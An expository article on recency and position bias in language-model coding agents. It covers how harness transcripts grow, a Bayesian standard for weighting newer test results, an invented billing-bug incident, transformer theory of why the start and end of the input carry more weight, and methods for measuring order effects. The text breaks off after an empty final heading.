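# Recency bias in language-model agents: over-weighting the latest message and misreading execution feedback

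## What an agent reads, and when favouring the latest message is an error

A language-model agent is a large language model that runs in a loop. It writes an action, such as a command to run a program's tests, reads the result, and writes the next action. Programmers use such agents to find and fix bugs, and a long job can take hundreds of steps. By then the model's input contains a lot of earlier text, some of it out of date, and the model has to judge how much each piece still matters.

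Recency bias is the tendency to give the newest information more weight than its newness justifies. An agent with this bias might drop a sound diagnosis because of one odd test result, or rewrite part of a program only because the last error message mentioned it. Primacy bias gives too much weight to the earliest information. Both are forms of position bias, which is any effect of information's position that its content does not justify. Language models show both, so an agent's mistake is not necessarily caused by over-weighting the latest message.

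### The loop

The harness is an ordinary program that runs the model's actions and decides what text the model receives next. The transcript is all the text the model receives at a given step. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the instructions, the list of available tools and the user's request, and sends them to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a shell command. For a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the call and its output to the transcript, and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer.

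Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a session in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures. It reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, and runs the tests again, and they all pass. In an append-only transcript, the three failures remain word for word, even though the later edit has made them out of date.

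Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, writes one turn of the loop as

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

where C is the transcript, a the action, o the text that came back, and ⊕ means "append". The newest result therefore stands last, and the reason has nothing to do with its importance. In Codex the old transcript is an exact prefix of the new one because the provider can then reuse the computation it has already done on that prefix. Changing something near the top would throw the saving away.

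The last item in a transcript may be neither a tool result nor a user request. Codex, for example, also appends a message when the user changes the working directory or the permissions. An agent can ask for several tool calls at once, and some harnesses run read-only calls in parallel, so the order of the results may reveal little about the order of events. When a transcript grows too long, the harness compacts it, replacing the history with a shorter list of items meant to represent it. If compaction drops an early detail, an agent that later fails to use it is missing information, not showing recency bias.

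### Logs, test output and program traces

Execution feedback is the text that comes from running something. Codex stores it in a record with a type, an identifier that links the result to the call, and an output field. That field contains only a string with whatever the command printed.

Much of that string was meant for people. OpenTelemetry's *Logs*, the documentation of a standard for recording what software does, defines a log as a timestamped text record. Structured logs have fixed fields with stable names and types. Semistructured logs have labelled values, but the labels may differ between programs. Unstructured logs are free text, with the time, the error and the server's name wherever the programmer chose to put them. They are harder for software to parse because each format needs its own pattern, but people find them easier to read, and developers often use them while a program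 is still being written, which is when coding agents do much of their work.

Test output has a more regular format. When a check fails in pytest, a common testing tool for Python, the output shows the line that failed, the returned value beside the expected one, and the file and line number. It ends with a short summary that names the failed test, as the sample in pytest's *How to write and report assertions in tests* shows. Python's error reports are similar. A traceback, which lists the function calls in progress when an error occurred, is headed "most recent call last" and ends with the type of error and its message. If a second error occurs while the program is handling the first, Python prints the original error above the later one, as an example in Python's *traceback* documentation shows. So the latest event tends to come last within a single message as well as in the transcript around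 it.

A program trace is much more detailed. It records the calls a program made while running, the values that went in and came out, the variables that changed, and the branches it took. Repair tools commonly flatten all this into lines of text. Huang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Perspective Agentic Program Repair via Code Property Graphs and Temporal Execution Graphs*, counted an average of 2.38 million events per fault in a sample of 100 Java bugs, and only 0.55% of those events fell within the methods that the developers later changed to fix the bug. No model can usefully read a trace that long from top to bottom. A more compact form puts the recorded values in a comment at the end of each line of source code.

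### When newer evidence deserves more weight

Newer evidence often deserves more weight. A test result from after an edit describes the current program, while earlier results may be out of date. Calling an agent biased therefore requires a standard for how much weight the newer result should have had, which probability theory provides for simple cases.

Suppose a payment service is equally likely to be working or broken. Two status checks come in. Each is right 80% of the time, whichever state the service is in, and their errors are independent. The first check reports that the service is working, and the second reports that it is broken.

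If the service cannot have changed between the checks, the right belief is 50/50, regardless of which report came last. Each report shifts the odds by a factor of four, in opposite directions, so the two cancel.

Now suppose there was a 30% chance that the service switched state between the checks. The chance that it was working was 80% after the first report, so just before the second report it is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, which leaves 0.38 for broken. The second report is four times as likely if the service is broken as if it is working, so the weights are 0.38 × 0.8 = 0.304 for broken and 0.62 × 0.2 = 0.124 for working. The chance that the service is broken is therefore 0.304 / (0.304 + 0.124), or about 71%. A reader who is 95% sure that the service is broken has over-weighted the latest report, while one who stays at 50% has under-weighted it by treating the service's state as fixed.

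Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, give the general rule, which they derived for the study of human decisions. It works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, where evidence simply adds up:

Lₙ = ψ(Lₙ₋₁, H) + LLRₙ

Here Lₙ is the belief after the nth report, LLRₙ is the strength of that report on its own, and H is the chance that the state switched since the previous one. The function ψ shrinks the old belief to allow for the switch:

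ψ(L, H) = L + log[(1 − H)/H + e⁻ᴸ] − log[(1 − H)/H + eᴸ]

With H = 0 the last two terms cancel, and the old belief carries over whole. With H = 0.5 everything cancels and history counts for nothing. For the two status checks the rule gives these values:

| Chance that the state switched | Right belief in the later report |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 58% |
| 30% | 71% |
| 50% | 80% |

If a switch were certain, the earlier report would support the later one, but even that would justify only 94%, so 95% is too high whatever the chance of a switch.

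The size of an error is easiest to state in nats, the unit of log-probability. A rise of one nat multiplies a probability, or here the odds, by about 2.7. A single 80% report is worth 1.39 nats, but with a 30% chance of a switch, the earlier report is worth only 0.49. Subtracting that from the later report's 1.39 gives the right belief, which is 0.90 nats in favour of the later report. The reader at 95% is at 2.94 nats, about two too high, and the reader at 50% is 0.90 too low.

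Reports can differ in reliability. If the earlier check were 95% reliable and the later one 80%, and nothing could have changed, the earlier report would have an 83% chance of being right, so a reader who gave each report 50% would already be favouring the newer one. A reader may also handle order perfectly and still misjudge the checks. Someone who wrongly took both to be 95% reliable would give the later report 90% in the 30% case, which looks like recency bias but comes from trusting the checks too much. The case where nothing can have changed avoids this problem, because equal reliabilities cancel whatever their size. An initial leaning towards one state could still distort the result, which is one reason experimenters present the same reports in both orders.

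For an agent, the chance of a switch depends mostly on what it has just done. If it runs a test twice and only lists a directory in between, the program has probably stayed the same, so a changed result suggests that the test is unreliable. If it rewrote the function under test between the runs, the earlier result is nearly worthless. A fixed preference for the latest message would get the second case right and the first one wrong. Part of any such preference comes from how the underlying networks treat position, which is unrelated to whether a file has changed.

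### An invented incident

The following incident is invented. A company bills its customers in euros. Something is wrong with its invoices, and it sets an agent to repair the billing program. The agent first runs the billing job, which prints a log. It then lists a directory, reads the price file and checks the installed packages, all without surprises. Last, it runs the tests. In shortened form, the feedback in its transcript is this:

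```
09:14:02 INFO billing: run started
09:14:02 INFO config: no currency in billing.toml, using default USD
09:14:03 INFO customers: 212 records loaded
09:14:03 INFO prices: list loaded
09:14:05 INFO billing: 212 draft invoices written

(directory listing, price file, package check)

    def test_total():
>       assert format_total(draft) == "€1,250.00"
E       assert '$1,250.00' == '€1,250.00'
E        +  where '$1,250.00' = format_total(draft)
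test_invoice_formatter.py:31: AssertionError
FAILED test_invoice_formatter.py::test_total
```

The agent edits the invoice formatter.

The agent has probably edited the wrong thing. The amount is correct but the currency is wrong, and it is the same currency that the configuration loader fell back to. If the formatter received a draft in US dollars, it worked correctly. Changing it to always print a euro sign would make the test pass but leave the program billing in dollars. The log line does not quite prove that the formatter is correct, since it might ignore the draft's currency, but checking the value it received would show whether it does.

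Unlike the status checks, the two messages in this incident do not contradict each other, and both are true. The agent has to judge which part of the program to change. If it has a recency bias, seeing the assertion last will make it more likely to edit the formatter than the content of the messages warrants.

How well the latest message locates a fault also depends on the kind of failure. Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, point out that a crash usually occurs close to the fault, when something first goes wrong. An assertion fails only after a wrong value has reached a test, and the traceback then leads to the same line of the test wherever the fault is. If the loader had crashed on the missing currency, the last message would have pointed to the loader, and an agent that always followed the last message would have appeared to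 be good at debugging.

The set-up deliberately logs the fallback at level INFO. By default, pytest shows captured log messages only from WARNING upwards, according to its *How to manage logging*, so an agent that ran only the tests would not have seen the line. This agent did see it, so it cannot be excused for the edit on the grounds that it lacked the information.

### Four errors that can produce the same edit

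The most obvious explanation is that the agent over-weighted the latest turn. If so, it went to the formatter because the message about the formatter came last. In that case, it would have been more likely to open the configuration if it had run the tests first and the billing job afterwards, because the line about the default currency would then have come near the end.

An agent may also copy an action that has already failed. Suppose it edits the formatter, the test fails again, and it writes the same edit a second time. The harness has put the first edit into the transcript verbatim, where the model can reproduce it. The newest text is the error message, which is evidence against the edit, but the agent has followed its own older text instead. Advice to pay less attention to the latest message could make this worse.

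An agent trusts stale evidence when it acts on feedback that was true of an earlier state but is presented as current. For example, a colleague might already have put the euro setting back when the harness supplies a test result saved before the correction. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (Gao, Yang and Yang, 2026) describes such a case, in which an old failure report, supplied after a successful repair, led a model to reintroduce the defect. The agent's weighing of the message may be entirely reasonable, given how the harness presented it, but the agent lacks a correct label for the version of the program the message describes.

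The root cause of a failure is the fault that produced it, here the missing currency and the loader's silent fallback. The symptom is the place where the failure became visible, here the formatter. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, draw a similar distinction in records of agents' own failed runs, between the decisive error and the first observable sign of it. An agent that mistakes the symptom for the root cause would edit the formatter, where the failure appeared, even if the assertion were at the very top of the transcript.

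In the incident as it stands, this last error is the hardest to tell from over-weighting the latest turn, because the symptom is often also the newest message. Causes come before their effects, and a transcript that grows by appending usually keeps them in that order. One way to separate the two errors is to move the assertion, or put a different message after it, and check whether the agent still edits the formatter. Repeatedly observing the agent in the unchanged incident would not distinguish them.

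## Why transformers give more weight to the start and end of their input

Almost every large language model is a transformer, a neural network that passes a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of similar layers. Each position in the row has a vector, a long list of numbers. Before the first layer, the vector represents only the token at that position, and the layers then add information from other positions. The model computes its next token from the top layer's vector at the last position, so each token's influence depends on how much it contributed to that vector. When an agent is about to choose an action, the last position is the end of the transcript, right after the newest log or test result.

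### The parts of a transformer that deal with position

Attention is the operation that moves information between positions. Each layer computes a query, a key and a value from every position's vector. To update a position, the layer scores that position's query against the keys, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values.

The causal mask limits each position to itself and the positions before it. Models learn by predicting the next token, and without the mask they could look that token up. As a side effect, every later position can draw on the first, which can draw only on itself.

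A residual connection adds the result of attention to the vector already at each position, so the position keeps much of its own content from one layer to the next.

On its own, the score from comparing a query with a key doesn't depend on the distance between them, so designers add that information through a positional encoding. ALiBi, a simple one, subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to the distance between the two positions. Rotary encoding (RoPE), which the Llama 3 and Qwen models use, rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so the score depends partly on how far apart they are.

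### What attention would do on its own

In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked out how a token's influence changes over many layers of attention. The attention weights of one layer form a matrix A, whose row i lists the weight that position i gives to each position. Multiplying the matrices of successive layers adds up the contributions of every route by which a token's information can reach the last position.

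A random walk can trace the routes backwards. It starts at the last position in the top layer and moves down one layer at a time, with the attention weights as the probabilities of stepping to each position. The mask prevents any step towards the end of the text, so a walk that reaches the first token stays there. Every permitted position has some weight, so each layer gives the walk a chance of reaching that token. Given enough layers, nearly every walk ends there, regardless of the text's content. Wu and colleagues proved this for attention with bounded weights, and showed that the share of walks ending on any other token shrinks exponentially with depth.

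Encodings that favour nearby tokens counteract this drift, but their effect weakens as layers are added. For an ALiBi-style penalty of strength m, the proof shows that the most influential token after t layers is about t/(eᵐ − 1) tokens back. With m = 0.5, that is 18 or 19 tokens back after 12 layers and 37 after 24, even though the penalty favours the nearest token within each layer.

Trained models with dozens of layers plainly do use more than their first token. Wu and colleagues left that discrepancy as an open problem.

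### Three forces on the last position

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, correct the theory by putting the residual connection back. They describe one layer as

R = (1 − λ)I + λA

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every position as it was, and λ is a number between 0 and 1, the share of attention in the update. Setting λ to 1 gives the earlier theory. Multiplying over T layers gives

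P = R_T · R_{T−1} · … · R₁

and the last row of P lists how much each input token contributes to the last position. In the backward walk, each layer now means staying put with probability 1 − λ and taking an attention step with probability λ. The shares in a row always add up to one, so whatever one part of the text gains, another loses.

The causal mask shifts influence towards early tokens, because each added layer raises or leaves unchanged the share held by any opening stretch of text. Residual connections keep influence at recent tokens, since a smaller λ means fewer steps back. An encoding that favours nearby positions shortens those steps, which adds to the recency bias. The proofs assume that later positions attend, on the whole, to later places than earlier positions do. This assumption failed in 0.42% of comparisons in rotary models and in at most one in a million in ALiBi models.

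These forces need not produce a U-shaped pattern. Herasimchyk and colleagues construct a three-token example that satisfies the same assumption but gives the middle token about 84% of the influence. Whether a real model gives more weight to both ends depends on the strength of each force, so it has to be measured.

### Four tokens by hand

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, uses a version of the model that is simple enough to work out on paper. Each position gives equal attention to itself and everything before it, and λ is the same in every layer. With four tokens and λ = 0.5, one layer looks like this:

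| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Position 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Position 3 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0 |
| Position 4 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.625 |

In the last row, attention gives each of the four tokens a weight of 0.25, which λ halves to 0.125. The residual connection adds 0.5 to the weight of the position's own token.

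In the second layer, position 4 mixes the four vectors from the first layer, again in the proportions of the last row. All four vectors contain some of token 1, so its share is 0.125 × 1 + 0.125 × 0.25 + 0.125 × 0.167 + 0.625 × 0.125 = 0.255. Token 4 is only in the vector at position 4, so its share is 0.625 × 0.625 = 0.391. Tokens 2 and 3 have shares of 0.193 and 0.161, so the four shares form a lopsided U that is highest at the end.

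The same arithmetic for other settings shows how much depends on depth and on λ:

| Setting | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, λ = 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 2 layers, λ = 1 (no residual connection) | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 10 layers, λ = 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 10 layers, λ = 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.46 |

Without the residual connection, the preference for the end disappears. With it, ten layers at λ = 0.5 still put almost all the weight on the first token, while a smaller λ restores the U shape. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove more generally that any fixed λ above zero causes this collapse in a deep enough network, and that only a λ that shrinks fast enough from layer to layer prevents it.

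### How well the theory fits trained models

For that reason Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated λ separately for each layer of a trained model, from the size of what attention adds and the size of the vector it adds to. They then compared the predicted profile with measured influence in ten models, from 3 billion to 176 billion parameters, using 256-token passages from each of three collections of text. They measured influence by how strongly the probability of the predicted next token responds to a tiny change in each input token.

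A prediction's error is the average distance its influence would have to move to match the measured profile, as a fraction of the passage's length. The attention-only theory had an error of 0.62, and fixing λ at one half reduced this only to 0.60. Estimating λ for each layer reduced it to 0.09.

This result is impressive for the ALiBi models because A came entirely from the mask and the distance penalties, with no information about the content of the text. Rotary encoding does not allow position to be separated from content in this way, so the researchers averaged measured contributions of attention over many passages. That prediction therefore depended more on the trained model. The method of estimating λ also matters. On one of the collections, a simpler estimate gave a mean distance of 0.24, compared with 0.10 for the preferred estimate.

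Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, object that tracing attention through the layers does not measure what a position contributes to the prediction. Herasimchyk and colleagues partly answer this objection. They repeated the comparison by blanking out one token at a time, and the theory was off by 0.10, while the two ways of measuring influence differed by 0.06. They also scaled the output of attention in six models to 80% or 120% of normal. The theory predicted the direction of the change at both ends of the text every time, although four of the 24 measured changes were too small to distinguish from zero. It overstated the size of the change. In Qwen2.5-7B, it predicted that weakening attention would raise the share of the last 26 tokens by 5.3 percentage points, but the measured increase was 2.2 points.

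Rahimi and colleagues' own measurements showed recency bias growing with depth, although in theory the causal mask favours early tokens more with every layer. They slid a ten-word window along ordinary prose, so that the same words took every position in turn, and measured how much the prediction depended on each position at each layer. In four models, the last two words held 30% to 40% of the importance in the early layers, where an even split would give 20%, and the last word held nearly all of it by the final layer. Scrambling the words barely changed the profiles. The apparent contradiction arises because the two analyses measure different things. By the upper layers, the last position already contains information gathered from earlier words, and the model predicts from that position alone, so the importance measured at a late position partly reflects the importance of early words.

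In the billing incident from the previous section, the instructions and list of tools that open the agent's transcript would be at the favoured start. The failed assertion about the euro sign is at the favoured end, and the log line about the default currency falls somewhere between, where influence is lowest. This is only an extrapolation. Herasimchyk and colleagues tested passages of up to 2,048 tokens, over which their theory still beat both alternatives, but an agent's transcript can be many times longer.

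### Untrained networks and rotary encoding

Chowdhury's main finding is that the U exists before any training. Chowdhury gave a 24-layer Qwen2 network random weights and measured how strongly its output at the last position responded to each of 2,048 input tokens. The response was high at the start, very low in the middle, and high again at the final token. Removing the rotary encoding barely changed this profile (rank correlation 0.99). Untrained GPT-2 networks, which handle position differently, also had a U.

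This is compatible with the claim that encodings strengthen recency, because it applies before training and the recency effect appears after. In an untrained network, the queries and keys are random vectors with no preferred direction. Rotating them produces equally random vectors, so rotation cannot make near keys match better than far ones, and attention spreads evenly. Training gives queries and keys consistent directions. Once a query and a key point roughly the same way, rotating them apart by an angle that grows with distance weakens the match. Wu and colleagues derive this decay for the slowly rotating parts of the vectors, which trained models mostly use.

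There is some direct evidence from trained models. *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) tested Llama and GPT-J, an older open model, on tasks with worked examples in the prompt. It reports that reducing the positional part of the attention scores in selected attention units made accuracy vary less with the order of the examples in all ten combinations of model and dataset. For Llama on a sentiment task, the standard deviation of accuracy fell from 0.30 to 0.18.

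ALiBi is different again, because its penalty does not depend on learned directions and acts from the first step. Chowdhury therefore goes beyond the result in saying that efforts to flatten positional encodings, including ALiBi, are based on a misunderstanding of the network. Chowdhury also makes the fair criticism of Herasimchyk and colleagues that a λ measured in trained networks cannot show what the architecture does by itself. The measurements on random weights do show this.

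Training then changes how influence is distributed. In the pretrained Qwen2, the ratio between the highest and lowest influence was about 1,000, up from about 100 before training, and the spike at the final token had spread over the last 10% to 15% of the text. The spreading is probably the more important change for agents. A test report takes up hundreds of tokens, and the last token of a transcript is often a formatting marker that opens the model's turn. A spike one token wide would favour that marker, so a preference for the whole latest message requires a broader spike.

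### What training adds

A model may learn to favour nearby text during pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, because the next word in continuous prose mostly depends on the last few sentences. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, tested whether demands of this kind could produce position bias. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a small Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. Models trained to repeat the whole list in any order did so almost perfectly, but tended to begin with the first words. Models trained to repeat only the last one to seven words favoured the end. When the GPT-2 models were trained on both tasks, they recalled words at the start and end of the list better than those in the middle. The Llama model trained on both still recalled nearly everything, but it started from either end of the list.

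The preference for the end follows from the task. The preference for the start is less obvious, since repeating a whole list makes every word equally important. Salvatore and colleagues gave the same task to T5, a transformer that reads its input without a causal mask, and it began anywhere in the list. A recurrent network, which has no attention mask but reads from left to right, began at the start. Reading in one direction therefore seems to be part of the cause.

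Wu and colleagues got a compatible result with small attention-only networks. A U-shaped bias appeared when the correct answer in training was always at the first or last position, provided the network had a positional encoding, but not when the answer was equally likely to be anywhere. The two experiments show that a mixture of demands can produce the bias, but neither used real text, so it remains unclear whether web pages and books contain the right mixture.

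If training can create the bias, different training should reduce it. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model largely overcame its weakness with information in the middle after training on questions whose answers could be anywhere in a long input. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) reports that continuing pretraining for longer on long texts also improved performance. This improvement counts against Chowdhury's conclusion that standard training does not remove the valley, though Chowdhury measured the response to tiny changes in the input, while these studies measured how well models retrieved information.

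Another plausible but unproven cause is chat training. To turn a pretrained model into an assistant, developers train it on conversations in which the right output is a reply to whatever the user has just written. The model might learn to answer the final message and then treat a test result the same way.

Some training methods may teach models to give more weight to the end of their input. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reasoning model whose training counts only the final reply in each conversation, and *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey, mentions a method that doubles the weight of the last two rounds. However, both methods reward good replies at the end of a conversation, and a good reply may depend on something the user wrote much earlier. The Mellum2 developers also cut each conversation at several points, so that earlier replies also serve as final replies.

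The most direct comparison goes against the conjecture. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) thought that instruction tuning might increase the weight on the start of the input, where instructions usually stand. In *Lost in the Middle*, they compared MPT-30B before and after this tuning. Both versions were more accurate when the relevant document was near the start or end of the input than in the middle, but the gap between the best and worst positions was smaller after tuning, at about 4 percentage points instead of nearly 10. The smallest Llama 2 model favoured only the end, with or without chat training. These are old models, and the test moved a document within one prompt, not a message within a conversation.

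Two other findings suggest how chat training could still have such an effect. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) located the attention units in Llama 3.1 8B that carry an opinion the user has stated. Chat training more than doubled the effect of the ten strongest such units in early layers, from 0.051 to 0.116, and left the units that retrieve the answer almost unchanged. The experiment did not vary position, so the increase could reflect a stronger response to users wherever their messages appear. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models, which score replies during training, are biased toward answers at certain places in a list. A model trained on their scores could pick up the same bias. A proper test of the conjecture would move the same message between turns of a conversation, before and after chat training, which none of these studies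 did.

### Influence on the last token and errors of judgement

A large influence is not necessarily a mistake, since the newest message often deserves it, and the theory does not define how much is too much. The measurements also do not record which way a token pushes. If the failed assertion correctly led the agent to suspect the configuration loader, it would have a large influence on the next token, just as it would if it sent the agent to the formatter. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection between influence and task performance to later work, and Chowdhury does not claim that the measure predicts how accurately a model retrieves information.

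An agent also writes many tokens for each decision, often after a long stretch of reasoning, and the last position moves forward as it writes. If the reasoning repeats the log line about the default currency, that line becomes recent again, wherever it first appeared in the transcript. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models that reason before answering perform almost equally well wherever the information appears, and this repetition may be one reason.

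Even in small models, the architecture alone does not determine whether the start and end of the input get more weight. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages sway a model's judgements, gave two models conversations of fifty exchanges, five one-sided and 45 balanced, and then had them judge pieces of code. The bias score was −0.36 when the five one-sided exchanges came at the start, −0.39 when they came at the end and −0.38 when they were spread throughout, differences well within chance. One of the two models was Llama 3.2 3B, which has a causal mask, residual connections and rotary encoding.

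## Testing whether the order of a prompt changes the answer

Researchers can test for order effects by giving a model the same information in several orders and comparing its answers. This is more direct than measuring influence on the next token, which is hard to translate into decisions.

### The procedure

The tester chooses questions whose correct answers do not depend on the order of the material, and divides the material into parts, such as documents, answer options or messages. The model answers every question with the parts in every order, while the wording of each part stays the same.

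Making sure that order really is irrelevant takes some care. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, tested 18 models that read both text and images. They had to exclude 52 of the 70 questions in one collection because the question or its answer options referred to an image by its position.

If the first option is always called A, a preference for the letter A can be mistaken for a preference for the first position. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Put It Matters*, avoided this problem when testing models that compare audio recordings. Each recording kept the same arbitrary two-letter name when the order changed, so the correct answer was the same string in every order.

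Running every order is practical only when a prompt has a few parts, since four parts have 24 orders and ten have more than 3.6 million. A common substitute is a Latin square, a set of orders in which each part appears in each position exactly once. For three parts, the orders ABC, BCA and CAB are enough.

The basic measure is the gap between the best and worst position. If A(p) is the share of questions the model answers correctly when the decisive part is at position p, then

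gap = maxₚ A(p) − minₚ A(p)

Suppose a tester has five repair cases. In each, the model reads three independent messages, one of which identifies the fault, and chooses between two components. These results are invented:

| Case | Decisive message first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | wrong | right |
| 3 | wrong | wrong | right |
| 4 | wrong | right | wrong |
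| 5 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Accuracy | 40% | 40% | 60% |

The gap is 20 percentage points, but the flip rate is 60% because the answer changes in cases 2, 3 and 4. The gap is smaller than the flip rate because the model answers case 4 correctly only when the decisive message is in the middle, which partly cancels the advantage of the last position in the other cases.

Another measure is the share of questions that a model gets right in every order. In the table, only case 1 qualifies, so the share is 20%. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, call this worst-case accuracy and subtract it from average accuracy to get the accuracy drop. Average accuracy in the table is 47%, so the drop is 27 points.

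Both the flip rate and the accuracy drop depend on how many orders the tester tries, because an extra order can reveal a change but never undo one. This makes one of Liu, Go and colleagues' results harder to interpret. OpenAI's Decisions API, a service that picks one option from a list, kept 97.8% of its average accuracy in the worst case with four options, but only 44.2% with 151. They tried as many orders as there were options, so the API also had many more chances to fail on the longer list. The share of pairs of orders that give different answers, 40% in the table, does not rise just because the tester tries more orders.

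### Separating order from chance

A model may also change its answer even when the prompt stays the same. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that the output should in theory be identical every time at temperature zero, a setting that always selects the most probable token. In practice, providers process many users' requests together, and the arithmetic can differ slightly depending on what else is in the batch. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites this as a primary reason that identical requests to commercial models produce different outputs.

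These small differences matter most when a decision is close. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that run-to-run variation was negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Reordering a prompt is also most likely to change the answer when the decision is close, so run-to-run variation and prompt order tend to affect the same questions.

The remedy is to run one order repeatedly, as many times as there are different orders, and subtract:

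excess = flip rate across orders − flip rate across repeats of one order

Wang and colleagues kept the correct recording in place, shuffled the others, and counted how often a model went from right to wrong or the reverse. When the task was to compare durations, the rate was 17.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 19.3% for Qwen3.5 Omni Plus. Gemini also gave inconsistent answers on 16.2% of prompts that were repeated unchanged, against 8.5% for Qwen. Although the two rates after shuffling were similar, shuffling itself added nearly 11 points for Qwen and only about 1.5 for Gemini, an amount indistinguishable from zero.

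Most published flip rates include this noise. Paruchuri and colleagues tested six orders per question and five kinds of reordering. The most stable model, Gemini-Pro 3.1, changed its answer on 13.4% of questions, compared with 17% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 19% for ChatGPT 5.5. They ran the repeated-order control on only two Gemini models. In the conditions they checked, answers changed substantially more often when the order changed than when it was repeated, so order had a real effect there. The figures for the other models are best read as upper limits on that effect.

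Another reason the gap is prone to noise is that it is the largest value minus the smallest, so it can never be negative, and chance alone makes it positive. Suppose that position has no effect and a model answers 100 of 500 questions effectively by coin toss. The average gap over five positions would still be about 2.3 points.

### Early results

In 2021, people mostly used language models by showing them a few worked examples and letting them continue the pattern. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 four film reviews labelled positive or negative, then a new review to label. With one version of the model, reordering the same four examples could raise accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%.

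Part of the cause was recency bias. When three positive examples came before one negative example, the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. In a test of factual recall, it repeated the answers from all four examples too often, especially the last two. The excess, from first to last, was 8.5, 8.3, 14.3 and 16.1 percentage points.

The best-known result on long prompts has a different pattern, in which the start has a larger advantage over the middle than the end does. Liu, Lin and colleagues, whose comparison of models before and after instruction tuning appeared in the previous section, put one document containing the answer among others that did not. With 20 documents, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of questions correctly when the right document was first, 53.8% when it was tenth and 63.2% when it was last. With no documents, it scored 56.1%, which is higher than its score when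 the right document was tenth.

*HELMET* (2024) tested longer inputs, of up to 128,000 tokens, and got a different result. Models generally did best with material near the end, although some, including Llama 3, still tended to favour the beginning.

### Finding one document among twenty

Newer models do much better on this kind of test. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li and colleagues tested eight models, from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 to GPT-5.2 and the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4. They used 500 questions per language, each with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. They placed that document first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth and last in turn.

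They also moved the correct option through the four positions of a multiple-choice test, using prompts that asked the model to think step by step. The table gives the gaps in percentage points for seven of the models, run without extended reasoning.

| Model | Documents, English | Documents, Chinese | Multiple choice, English | Multiple choice, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
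| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

With English documents, the gaps run from 2.1 to 6.8 points, against 22 for GPT-3.5-Turbo in the older test. The smallest gaps are about what chance could produce with 500 questions. Some of the improvement may also come from the newer test being easier. Li and colleagues drew the other documents at random, which makes the right one easier to recognise, while the 2023 experiment filled the prompt with passages that a search engine had ranked as relevant.

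Larger models tend to have smaller gaps, but not always. GPT-5.2 has a gap of 20.8 points on Chinese multiple-choice questions, larger than that of the smallest Qwen model. Its gap on Chinese documents is only 2.7 points, so difficulty with Chinese alone cannot explain the larger one. Qwen3-32B, which looks stable in the table, has a gap of 29.5 points on Arabic multiple-choice questions. A developer who tested either model only in English would have missed these gaps.

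The favoured position also depended on the task. With documents, most models did better at the start and end than in the middle. With multiple choice, the first option generally had a clear advantage. The first option was always labelled A, so this could partly be a preference for the letter.

The previous section's evidence that position hardly matters to models that reason at length comes only from DeepSeek-V3.2 and V4. Li and colleagues examined 65 document questions on which V3.2 did better with reasoning than without it. In about two-thirds of them, the model without reasoning either failed to reconcile conflicting documents or overlooked the most relevant one. Reasoning seems to help because the model compares the documents before it answers.

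### Counting two thousand items

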